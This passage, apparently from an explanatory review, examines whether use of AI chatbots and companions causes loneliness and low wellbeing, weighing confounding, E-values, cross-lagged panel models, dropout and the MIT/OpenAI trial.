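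This widening also depends on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used a language model to classify participants' descriptions of their chatbots, 51% counted as companionship users. These users still had lower wellbeing, but the gap no longer widened with intensity. In a subsample of 237 people who donated their chats, those with a larger share of companionship conversations also had lower wellbeing, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the gap widened with intensity. The finding of lower wellbeing among companionship users is therefore better supported than the link with intensity, which is based on about 130 people who picked companionship from a list.

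In the paper's regression results, people with few confidants had lower wellbeing overall, but intensity of use had a more positive association with wellbeing for them than for others. The slope was about 0.36 for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average and 0.14 for someone whose network was one SD larger. Zhang and colleagues read this as a hint that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends. It could equally mean that isolated people gain more from the chatbot, and we can't tell which from a single survey. The regression results conflict with the university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks.

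Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, measured loneliness in 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. Most had sessions under half an hour, and about 1% had sessions over four hours. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, with a correlation of 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly correlated with loneliness. After adjustment for personality, social network size, problematic use and several other traits, the association with session length fell to 0.06 standard deviations of loneliness per standard deviation of session length.

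Liu and colleagues conclude that use "does not directly predict loneliness". Their standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14, which includes zero but also effects as large as many reported in this field. The study makes a large average effect of longer sessions unlikely if its adjustments are sound, but it can't rule out a small one. It also included too few very heavy users to reveal a threshold at several hours a day.

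These three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different groups. Perlis and colleagues compared daily users with the rest of the population, most of whom had barely used AI. The other two teams compared users of companion chatbots with one another. Their samples also leave out people who tried a companion chatbot, felt worse and stopped. If many did, the remaining heavy users will look healthier than people in general would if they used these chatbots heavily.

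### How earlier problems could produce these results

Past depression can explain why heavy chatbot users are more depressed than other people, even if chatbot use doesn't worsen depression. People who were depressed two years ago are more likely to be depressed now, because depression often lasts or returns. They are also more likely to use chatbots heavily, because people who feel low may want someone to talk to late at night.

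Perlis and colleagues didn't ask about past depression, and they acknowledge that psychiatric diagnoses from before the survey could explain their result. They also say their data are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

For the Character.AI users, the prior vulnerability could be isolation. A woman who moves to a new city and knows nobody has lower wellbeing and a reason to choose companionship over entertainment. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell them personal things.

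I estimate from the paper's coefficients that differences in network size would explain less than a third of the gap in wellbeing. By this estimate, companionship users' networks were about 0.3 SD smaller than other users' networks. Each SD of network size went with about 0.5 more wellbeing, so the difference would account for roughly 0.14 of the 0.48 gap. But two questions about confidants measure isolation only crudely, and network size doesn't measure grief, illness or a bad marriage.

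The donated conversations suggest that such problems often came before the chatbot use. Among the most revealing messages, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some users linked their mental health problems to childhood trauma, which chatbot use can't have caused. One recalled being called "bad" by foster parents. The study also found that companionship users who disclosed more had lower wellbeing, but this may be because people in more distress have more to disclose.

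Personality alone could produce the slight correlation between session length and loneliness. People high in *neuroticism*, a tendency to worry and feel bad easily, were much lonelier in Liu and colleagues' survey, with a correlation of 0.53, and they may also have had slightly longer sessions. Personality might also explain why intense Character.AI users had higher wellbeing. A warm, outgoing person may feel at ease with many chatbots, be proud of using them and be happy for unrelated reasons.

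The same pattern appears in other surveys of people who use chatbots socially. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, describes a German survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life or current events were often lonelier and more withdrawn than those who didn't, particularly if they were male or young.

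Dolan (2025), in *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, describes a study of 1,599 Danish high-school students by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt. Most of the 234 students who at first seemed to have friend-like conversations with chatbots were using them for practical purposes. Only 39 students, or 2.4% of the sample, used chatbots for company or emotional support. These 39 were lonelier than both non-users and practical users, and they were more likely to start a conversation when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. Low mood therefore seems to have prompted their conversations, though the conversations could still have made things worse. Dolan also writes that frequent social users did not necessarily become lonelier over time, but a survey that questioned each student once can't show that.

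Some researchers assume instead that poor mental health leads to chatbot use. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* treats depression as the predictor, companion use as the outcome and loneliness as the link between them. Researchers can run a regression on data from a single survey in either direction, so their choice of outcome is an assumption. Finding out which came first requires following people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* did this and found that people who felt less socially connected later increased their chatbot use.

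### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Critics can always suggest an unmeasured confounder, so it helps to ask how strong one would have to be to explain an association completely. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) proposes the *E-value*, the smallest *risk ratio* that the confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome. A risk ratio is the share of people with an outcome in one group divided by the share in another.

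The calculation starts from the most that a confounder can distort a risk ratio. Suppose that the confounder is *a* times as common among heavy users as among others, and that it multiplies the risk of depression by *b*. It can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

To find the E-value, we set *a* and *b* to the same number, *E*, and ask when the distortion equals the whole observed risk ratio, *RR*. That gives *E*² / (2*E* − 1) = *RR*, and the solution is

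*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.30. When an outcome is common, a standard way to approximate the risk ratio is to take the square root of the odds ratio, which here gives about 1.14. The E-value is then 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14), or about 1.54, so a confounder linked to both daily AI use and depression by risk ratios of about 1.5 could explain the whole association. The lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15, gives an E-value of about 1.35, so a still weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

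The square root works best when about half of people have the outcome, and here about a quarter did. Among less frequent users, 25.9% had at least moderate depression. Using that figure to convert the odds ratio gives a risk ratio of 1.21 and an E-value of about 1.7, so the finding is slightly more robust, but still fragile. By comparison, VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections. For Hill's heaviest smokers, with a risk ratio of 32, the E-value is about 64.

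Past depression alone could easily produce the association in the survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who have been depressed before are four times as likely as others to be depressed now, that 31% of daily AI users have been depressed before, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that AI use has no effect on depression. If the risk for people with no history of depression is 1 unit, the average risk is 0.69 + 0.31 × 4 = 1.93 units among daily users and 0.80 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.60 among everyone else. The risk ratio is 1.21, which matches the survey. I don't know whether past depression is this much more common among daily users, but it wouldn't be surprising.

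The meaning of an E-value depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for, because it measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, beyond those variables, to explain away the result. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for demographic traits, which leaves most of the possible confounding from past depression, loneliness, unemployment and chronic illness unaccounted for. The same E-value would be more convincing in a study that had also adjusted for all four.

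VanderWeele and Ding stress that a low E-value means the evidence for a causal effect is weak, not that the effect is absent. The formula uses the greatest distortion that a confounder of a given strength could produce, and a rare confounder would distort the result less. The E-value also does not account for other sources of error, such as depressed people remembering their use differently.

### Adjustments that help and adjustments that mislead

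Measuring more traits and adjusting for them all can make the answer less accurate, because adjustment only helps when a trait causes chatbot use, or is a proxy for something that does, and is not a result of it.

In the earlier invented table, adjusting for living alone removed the whole 15-point rise in loneliness from the lightest users to the heaviest. The same numbers could appear in a table that recorded whether people had lost touch with friends instead of whether they lived alone. If they lost touch before they ever used a chatbot, the adjustment correctly removes a false gradient. But if they lost touch because they spent their evenings with a chatbot, the 15 points are real harm and the adjustment hides all of it. In that case, losing touch is a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to know whether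 the chatbot use or the loss of contact came first, which she can't calculate from the table.

Liu and colleagues adjusted for two possible mediators. One was the size of people's social networks, which long hours with a chatbot might shrink. The other was problematic use, which rose with session length (a correlation of 0.30) and which they describe as a pathway from longer sessions to loneliness. Because the model holds problematic use constant, the remaining association of 0.06 excludes any harm that longer sessions do through compulsive use.

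Adjusting for problematic use can also create a false association. If two people have the same high score for problematic use, but one has long sessions and the other has short ones, something else must have raised the second person's score. Loneliness is a plausible cause. Among people with equal scores, short sessions will therefore tend to go with loneliness, which makes long sessions look less harmful than they are. This distortion, called *collider bias*, arises whenever researchers adjust for something that both the exposure and the outcome affect.

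So the raw correlation of 0.10 may be too high, because it is not adjusted for personality, and the adjusted 0.06 may be too low, because the adjustment removes some consequences of use. Both numbers are small in this survey, so the choice between them hardly matters. It would matter a lot in a study where adjustment reduced a large association to zero.

The role of network size in Zhang and colleagues' results is ambiguous. The wellbeing gap for companionship users falls from 0.48 to 0.22 in a model that includes network size, partly because this model also leaves out intensity of use, which the researchers had previously held constant. Any part of the drop due to network size has two possible explanations. Either isolated people sought companionship from chatbots, in which case the smaller gap is closer to the truth, or companionship with chatbots led people to neglect their friends, in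 which case the larger gap is closer.

The safest traits to adjust for are those that chatbot use can't have changed, such as age, childhood adversity and psychiatric diagnoses made before the person first used a chatbot. Personality is a reasonable choice because it changes slowly, although personality questions about worry and low mood overlap with the outcomes themselves. For current friendships, sleep or employment, researchers would do best to report results with and without the adjustment and say whether each result assumes that these changed before or after chatbot use began. A questionnaire could also ask how many close friends people had before they started using chatbots, though lonely people may remember this differently.

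### When vulnerable people are also harmed more

Prior vulnerability may be a confounder, an effect modifier or both, and this affects how much of the gap between light and heavy users is harm caused by chatbot use. In each invented population below, heavy users are on average 6 points lonelier than light users.

| Role of vulnerability | Vulnerable share of light → heavy users | Loneliness of vulnerable people, light → heavy use | Loneliness of other people, light → heavy use | Average loneliness, light → heavy use |
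|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder only | 20% → 40% | 60 → 60 | 30 → 30 | 36 → 42 |
| Effect modifier only | 40% → 40% | 60 → 75 | 30 → 30 | 42 → 48 |
| Both | 20% → 30% | 60 → 70 | 30 → 30 | 36 → 42 |

Suppose chatbot use causes all the differences within each group. In the first population, heavy use harms nobody. In the second, it causes the whole gap by making vulnerable people, and only them, 15 points lonelier. In the third, heavy users would average 39 if they cut down to light use, because 30% of them would each improve by 10 points. Heavy use therefore causes 3 of the 6 points, and the other 3 exist because vulnerable people were more likely to become heavy users.

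A researcher who measures vulnerability can test whether it changes the link between chatbot use and mental health by comparing light and heavy users within each group. Perlis and colleagues grouped people by age, and Zhang and colleagues by motive and social network. The Character.AI survey found no sign that having few confidants changed the gap between companionship users and others, though the interval was wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction. This is weak evidence against the popular ideas that AI companionship harms isolated people most or helps them most.

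Liu and colleagues looked for effect modification by sorting participants into seven types. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had high use and below-average loneliness. "Lonely moderate users", 14%, had similar levels of problematic use but were much lonelier. The researchers argue that similar use can lead to very different outcomes depending on the person. But loneliness and use were among the traits that defined the types, so some types were bound to combine high use with low loneliness. The types also overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of how well people fit their own group, which runs from −1 to 1, the average was −0.04, so the typical participant fitted another type about as well as their own.

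Splitting people into groups doesn't remove confounding either, because vulnerability varies within each group. Suppose a survey finds that among people with a history of depression, heavy users are 10 points lonelier than light users, while among people without one, heavy and light users are equally lonely. This pattern could be effect modification, but it could also appear because people with more severe histories use chatbots more. "A history of depression" covers both a single episode ten years ago and three recent stays in hospital. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result, noting that people with lower wellbeing may both seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensely.

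## Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

A *panel study* surveys the same people several times, so researchers can check whether chatbot use changes before or after loneliness does. This removes the most basic weakness of a single survey, because loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January. But people who used chatbots heavily in January might have been lonelier in May anyway, and researchers disagree about how well these studies account for that possibility.

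### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers usually analyse panel studies with a *cross-lagged model*, which tests both directions at once. With surveys in January and May, it consists of two equations:

May loneliness = *a* × January loneliness + *b* × January use + other influences

May use = *c* × January use + *d* × January loneliness + other influences

The numbers *a* and *c* describe how stable people's loneliness and chatbot use are over time. The number *b* describes whether use predicts later loneliness. Suppose *b* is 2 points for each daily hour, and two women both scored 40 for loneliness in January, when one used a chatbot for an hour a day and the other for three hours. The model predicts that the heavier user will score 4 points higher in May. The number *d* describes whether, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones used them more by May. If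 *b* and *d* are both positive, heavier use predicts more loneliness later, and greater loneliness predicts heavier use later.

The first equation includes January loneliness, so it compares heavy users with lighter users who were equally lonely that month. This deals with the simplest kind of reverse causation.

### Comparing people with their own average

That comparison is less fair than it looks. In the invented example below, Ruth and Karl answer four surveys about their chatbot use and their loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100.

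| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, minutes a day | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Ruth, loneliness | 28 | 32 | 32 | 28 | 30 |
| Karl, minutes a day | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 105 |
| Karl, loneliness | 58 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 60 |

Karl uses the chatbot for 90 minutes a day more than Ruth and is 30 points lonelier, so comparing them makes chatbots look harmful. Comparing each of them with their own average makes chatbots look helpful. At surveys 1 and 2, both were using the chatbot less than usual, and their loneliness score at the next survey was 2 points above their average. At survey 3, both were using it more than usual, and their next score was 2 points below average. Whenever they were lonelier than usual at one survey, they were also using the chatbot more than usual at the next. This pattern is consistent with both turning to the chatbot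 when they feel lonely and feeling less lonely as a result.

An ordinary cross-lagged model does not detect this. Fitted to the six pairs of consecutive surveys, it estimates that each extra hour of daily use predicts 5.5 *more* points of loneliness at the next survey. This happens because one loneliness score is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is. Karl's heavy use is further evidence that he is usually lonely, so it improves the prediction of his next score even though it did not raise that score.

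The false result can be as large as the real effects researchers are looking for. Suppose that 60% of the variance in loneliness scores comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from passing moods and careless answers. Suppose also that chatbot use has a correlation of 0.3 with lasting loneliness and none with the passing part, and that it affects nobody. Loneliness scores from two surveys will then have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and use will have a correlation of 0.3 × √0.6, or 0.23, with each of them. The model's estimate for the effect of use, in standard deviations, is

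(0.23 − 0.23 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.23²) ≈ 0.10.

Ellen Hamaker and colleagues described this problem in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* and warned that the ordinary model can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Their alternative, the *random-intercept* cross-lagged model, gives each person their own average and tests whether departures from it predict later departures. According to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, this adjusts for all stable differences between people whose influence is constant, including unmeasured ones. Childhood trauma and a lasting tendency to worry would both be examples. The model needs at least three surveys.

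*Beyond access*, a study of technology use and depression among older Chinese adults, illustrates how much the choice of statistical model can matter. People who persistently used technology in a narrow range of ways had persistently more depressive symptoms (correlation 0.56). But whether a person's range of use was wider or narrower than usual did not predict their symptoms at the next survey (estimate −0.01 SD, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.10).

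Methodologists still disagree about which model to use. In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas argued for models that separate out stable traits. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that random intercepts are neither always better nor always necessary. Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the ordinary cross-lagged model point to the many psychological theories about longer-lasting differences between people.

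The defenders have a point about chatbots. If three years of nightly conversations had already made Karl lonelier by survey 1, that harm would be part of his average, and a model that compares him only with his average would miss it. The random-intercept model is better suited to testing whether a person who uses a chatbot more than usual in one season is lonelier than usual in the next. But it can't account for causes that change during the study. If Karl loses his job between two surveys, he may use the chatbot more and become lonelier, and both changes will be departures from his average.

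### Four surveys in four countries

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is the largest panel study of social chatbot use and loneliness among adults. It covered 2,149 people, half in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. They received four surveys over 12 months, four months apart. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 people completed all four surveys and 466 completed three.

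The dose was how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including regular social conversations and companionship as well as advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use, and the average frequency hardly changed over the year. The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

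| Question | Single question on isolation | Broader measure of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people go on to use chatbots more? | Yes | Yes |
| Did people who used chatbots more go on to become lonelier? | Yes | No significant association |

There is therefore better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Dunn suggests that chatbot use affected only isolation because social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that "we wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image". Her explanation is plausible, and four months may be too short for a chatbot to change how connected someone feels to other people in general.

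The significant result could also be due to chance. If use had no effect on loneliness, two independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result almost 10% of the time. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. A significant result on only one measure also doesn't establish that use affected the two differently, because the estimates might be close together on either side of the cutoff.

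An ordinary cross-lagged model could easily show a significant effect for the single question and not for the broader measure, even if chatbot use had no effect. A single question measures lasting loneliness less well than a longer scale, so it leaves more for chatbot use to predict. In the calculation above, the false effect falls from 0.10 to 0.06 SD when the share of variance in scores due to lasting differences rises from 60% to 80%.

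How much this matters depends on the statistical model, which the study's abstract doesn't name. The abstract says that "increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness", which suggests that the researchers looked at changes within people. That would avoid most of the problem. Neither the abstract nor the reports by Hedrih and the Association for Psychological Science give coefficients, although the Association's report says that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness.

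Lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier still, a possibility Stanford HAI also raised when it summarised the earlier survey of Character.AI users. How serious this vicious circle would be depends heavily on the size of the coefficients. If each path had a coefficient of 0.1, a person whose loneliness rose by 1 SD would use chatbots 0.1 SD more four months later, and would be 0.01 SD lonelier as a result four months after that. That effect would fade almost at once. Coefficients of 0.5 would add 0.25 SD of loneliness in the first cycle, which would be a serious problem.

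Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection, but Hedrih reports that major events did not predict more chatbot use. This is evidence against the rival explanation that breakups both make people lonely and lead them to use chatbots more. It doesn't cover slower changes, such as a depressive episode or a fading friendship, which may be more common causes of loneliness.

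### Students and teenagers in China

Two Chinese panel studies measured something other than the amount of use. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured adolescents' dependence on AI in the spring and autumn of 2022. This was before ChatGPT's release, so the AI they asked about included voice assistants and social robots. Among the 3,843 adolescents who answered both times, anxiety and depression in spring predicted dependence in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict anxiety or depression in autumn. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting company each partly explained the link between early distress and later dependence, but wanting entertainment or practical help did not.

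With only two surveys, the researchers could not separate lasting differences between people from changes within them, so some of the path from distress to dependence may be false in the way described above. The same error would usually also create a false path from dependence to distress, but they didn't find one. Their null result is therefore more informative than their positive one, though the technology they studied was much weaker than what teenagers use now. Newer studies of teenagers are scarce, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes the evidence from following adolescents over time as "especially limited".

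Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students averaged 38.5 minutes a day on AI chat tools. The predictor was how supported they felt by the chatbot, which they rated on 20 questions adapted from a scale about support from people online. A student could score high after a few good conversations, so the score doesn't measure how much anyone used the tools.

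Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third, by 0.17 SD for each SD of support, or slightly under one point on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the link was only 0.04 SD and not significant. But students who felt more supported were also more anxious about social situations at the next survey, by about 0.16 SD both times. Socially anxious students later became lonelier. This indirect link between support and greater loneliness was 0.04 SD, much smaller than the direct link of 0.17 SD with lower loneliness.

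The direct link between chatbot use and lower loneliness appeared only among students who started with plenty of support from family and friends. The link was 0.29 SD for students one SD above average in real-life support, and 0.02 SD and not significant for those one SD below average. If this reflects a real effect, chatbots help well-supported students, who need them least, and neither benefit nor clearly harm isolated students.

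Hu's study deserves limited weight. Hu tried the random-intercept model, but it didn't reach a stable solution, so the results come from the ordinary model. That model would show a spurious positive path to social anxiety if anxious students generally prefer talking to chatbots. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average PHQ-9 score was almost the same at the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45, with similar SDs), yet the share of students scoring 10 or more rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

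### A year with Character.AI

The Stanford team that ran the earlier Character.AI survey also ran the year-long study *Living with AI Companions*. They reached 439 of its 1,182 participants a second time and asked the same six wellbeing questions both times, so they could adjust for how people were doing at the start.

They hypothesized that people who use companion chatbots heavily tend to keep doing so, and that this sustained use lowers their wellbeing. They split the relationship between early use and later wellbeing into an *indirect* path, which runs through use at the end of the year, and a *direct* path, which covers everything else. The numbers below are in standard deviations.

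| Measure of use | Early use → later use | Later use → later wellbeing | Indirect path | Direct path (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |

Each indirect path is the product of the two links before it. For intensity, 0.42 × −0.08 gives −0.03. All three indirect paths in the table were statistically significant, and none of the direct paths were. When the researchers replaced people's descriptions with their ratings of companionship as a purpose, the indirect path was −0.01 and no longer significant.

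Early use could still have been harmful despite the absence of a direct path, because the direct path leaves out any harm that runs through later use. Adding the direct and indirect paths gives a total association of about −0.06 SD of wellbeing for each SD of early intensity. This is small, and other differences between light and heavy users could account for it.

The indirect paths can't settle which came first, because the researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey. A woman might use Character.AI moderately in January, then lose her job in July and become unhappy. By the following January, she might be talking to her favourite characters for three hours a day. She would count in the model as a case of heavy use followed by low wellbeing, although the low wellbeing came first. Only the link from early use to later use has a clear order in time, and that link is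 unsurprising because habits tend to persist.

The researchers could have used the same data to test the opposite direction, by checking whether people with low wellbeing at the start used the chatbot more intensely a year later. But their published equations for later use don't include early wellbeing, so the study leaves open this question, which Folk and Dunn answered most clearly.

To check whether the timing of the measurements mattered, the team simulated people's chatbot use at points during the year by mixing answers from the two surveys in different proportions and adding random noise. The association with wellbeing was always negative, but it weakened as the mixture relied more on the earlier survey. The same pattern would appear if low wellbeing led people to use the chatbot late in the year. Mixing answers from two surveys also can't show what happened between them.

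Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbot, and the researchers counted their later use as zero. Leaving these people out strengthened the link between later intensity of use and wellbeing from −0.08 to −0.12. If wellbeing fell steadily with use, including them shouldn't have weakened the link. The weaker link suggests that they were worse off than the trend among continuing users predicts. Some may have quit because they were already struggling, or quitting may have done them little good.

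### Does time with chatbots replace time with people?

Social displacement is the most popular explanation for how heavy use could make people lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* tested it by asking people how much time they had spent with others in person each day over the past week, on a six-step scale from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours. People whose later use was one SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and people who spent one SD more time with others had wellbeing 0.14 SD higher. Multiplying these gives an indirect path from intensity of use to wellbeing of −0.02 SD. The results for companionship and self-disclosure were almost the same.

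The researchers conclude that displacement mainly explains the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing. Their data are compatible with this explanation but support it less strongly than the rest of the model. The team asked about time with other people only in the follow-up survey, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk. For example, a shy man who works from home might spend 20 minutes a day with other people both before and after he starts using Character.AI. He would count towards displacement even if he had only replaced time watching television with time using the chatbot.

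Spending less time with other people could also lead to heavier chatbot use. Someone whose best friend moves abroad, for example, may spend some of their newly free evenings with a chatbot. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure time with other people at the start as well, and ideally several times during the year. They could then check whether that time fell after people started using the chatbot more.

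Asking users directly may be a quicker way to find out whether chatbots displace offline social contact. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examines "self-attributed offline social displacement", meaning a loss of offline social contact that users attribute to the chatbot. People know things that a questionnaire can't capture, such as having turned down a dinner to keep chatting. But they are often wrong about why their habits changed, and a lonely person who has read that chatbots isolate people may blame the chatbot for a slow drift away from friends. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence for displacement, as their participants had more social contact when they gave up AI assistants.

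### People who drop out and changes between surveys

*Living with AI Companions* lost 62.9% of its original participants before the second survey. The researchers couldn't contact 59.5% of the original participants because they had left Prolific, the paid-survey website used to recruit them. Of the roughly 480 people still on the site, 439 (about 92%) completed the second survey. Most of the dropouts may therefore have left for reasons that had little to do with chatbots.

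Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each additional standard deviation of wellbeing lowered them by about 27%. The follow-up group therefore had proportionally fewer intense users and happy people than the original sample. In the paper's averages, agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" falls from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned. Much of the drop could be due to happier people leaving the study.

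Dropout distorts the measured link between chatbot use and wellbeing if people's chance of dropping out depends on how their wellbeing changed. Suppose heavy use makes 50 of 100 people 10 points lonelier and doesn't affect the other 50, so the average rise is 5 points. If 40 of the unaffected people return for the second survey but only 20 of those who became lonelier do, the observed rise is 3.3 points. The observed rise would be too high if the people who became lonelier were more willing to return.

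Comparing leavers with stayers at the start can't rule this out. Hu found no significant initial differences between the 1,200 students with complete data and the 300 without, and Huang and colleagues found small ones between adolescents who stayed and those who left. In my invented example, the two groups could have been identical at the start because they diverged later.

The Character.AI researchers used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The method works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The researchers used the number of surveys people had completed on Prolific, a reasonable choice that strongly predicted returning. The correction still depends on assumptions about unmeasured reasons for leaving, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't fully remove the bias those reasons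 cause.

In Folk and Dunn's study, 704 of the 2,149 participants completed only one or two surveys. One survey can't show change, and two are too few to separate a lasting trait from a passing mood. The effective sample for testing whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first is therefore closer to the 1,445 people who completed at least three.

Long gaps between surveys can also hide short-term effects. Suppose someone turns to a chatbot on Sunday night after a bad weekend, and the conversation cheers them up or keeps them from calling a friend. This all happens within days, so surveys four months apart will miss it. Surveys a year apart will also miss most of what happens in a depressive episode. A cross-lagged coefficient applies only to the interval over which researchers measured it, so a four-month estimate and a twelve-month estimate can differ even if both are correct.

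The chatbots also change during a study. The Character.AI researchers had no information about updates to the company's models or moderation rules between September 2024 and May 2026. An hour a day may have been quite a different dose at the end of that period than at the start, but a questionnaire would record the two as the same. Short daily surveys combined with usage logs would help with both problems, since researchers could date each change in mood, use and software to within a day.

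## The MIT and OpenAI trial, in which users chose their own dose

Unlike a survey or panel study, an experiment can assign the amount of chatbot use at random. The four-week trial that MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside their platform analysis instead randomized the kind of chatbot and the topic of conversation, and let participants choose how long to talk. Randomization guards against confounding only in comparisons between randomly assigned groups, so the trial's best-known finding, that heavier users ended up lonelier, is observational.

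### Nine ways of talking to ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Almost half already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the results mostly concern people who were used to general-purpose assistants or new to chatbots.

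Each participant got one of three modes: text, a voice instructed to be professional, or a voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive. Each also got one of three types of conversation. Some talked about whatever they liked, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

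The outcomes were loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), social contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The average loneliness score at the start was 2.22 (SD 0.77). Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of chatting, so their "initial" scores already included any effect of the first few days.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can show whether voice affects people differently from text, but not whether talking to ChatGPT is better or worse for them than not talking to it. Average loneliness and social contact both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.02 for each. If that is the change per week, loneliness fell by 0.08 points in total, or about 0.1 SD. They acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. A group without a chatbot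 would have gone through the same season, which is why Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave their comparison group word games instead.

### How long people talked

Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum they were asked to spend. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes and the heaviest 27.65. Most stayed near the low end, but a few used it for much longer.

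The conditions also affected time spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. They averaged 6.02 minutes in open-ended chats, 5.12 in personal ones and 4.92 in non-personal ones. Part of the gap between text and voice may exist because the team's rule for estimating time in text chats tends to give too low a figure. These gaps are small compared with the full range of 1 to 28 minutes, so most of the variation in dose came from the participants' own habits and circumstances.

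### What changed between March and October

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between the conditions as well as worse outcomes among heavier users. The table gives its statistically significant coefficients, all adjusted for age, gender and the person's initial score on the same scale. The comparisons between conditions also adjust for daily time with the chatbot. A dash means the team reported no significant difference.

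| March 2025 version | Loneliness | Social contact | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice compared with text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice compared with text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal compared with open-ended topics | 0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily time | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

On these figures, voice looked slightly better than text. According to the paper, the advantage faded with longer use, especially for the neutral voice, whose heavier users had less social contact and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

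Most of these findings disappeared when the team revised the paper in October 2025. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of the conditions. They still report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had "consistently worse outcomes", whichever condition they were in. People with personal prompts scored 0.09 points lower on dependence and 0.04 lower on problematic use, but neither difference was significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

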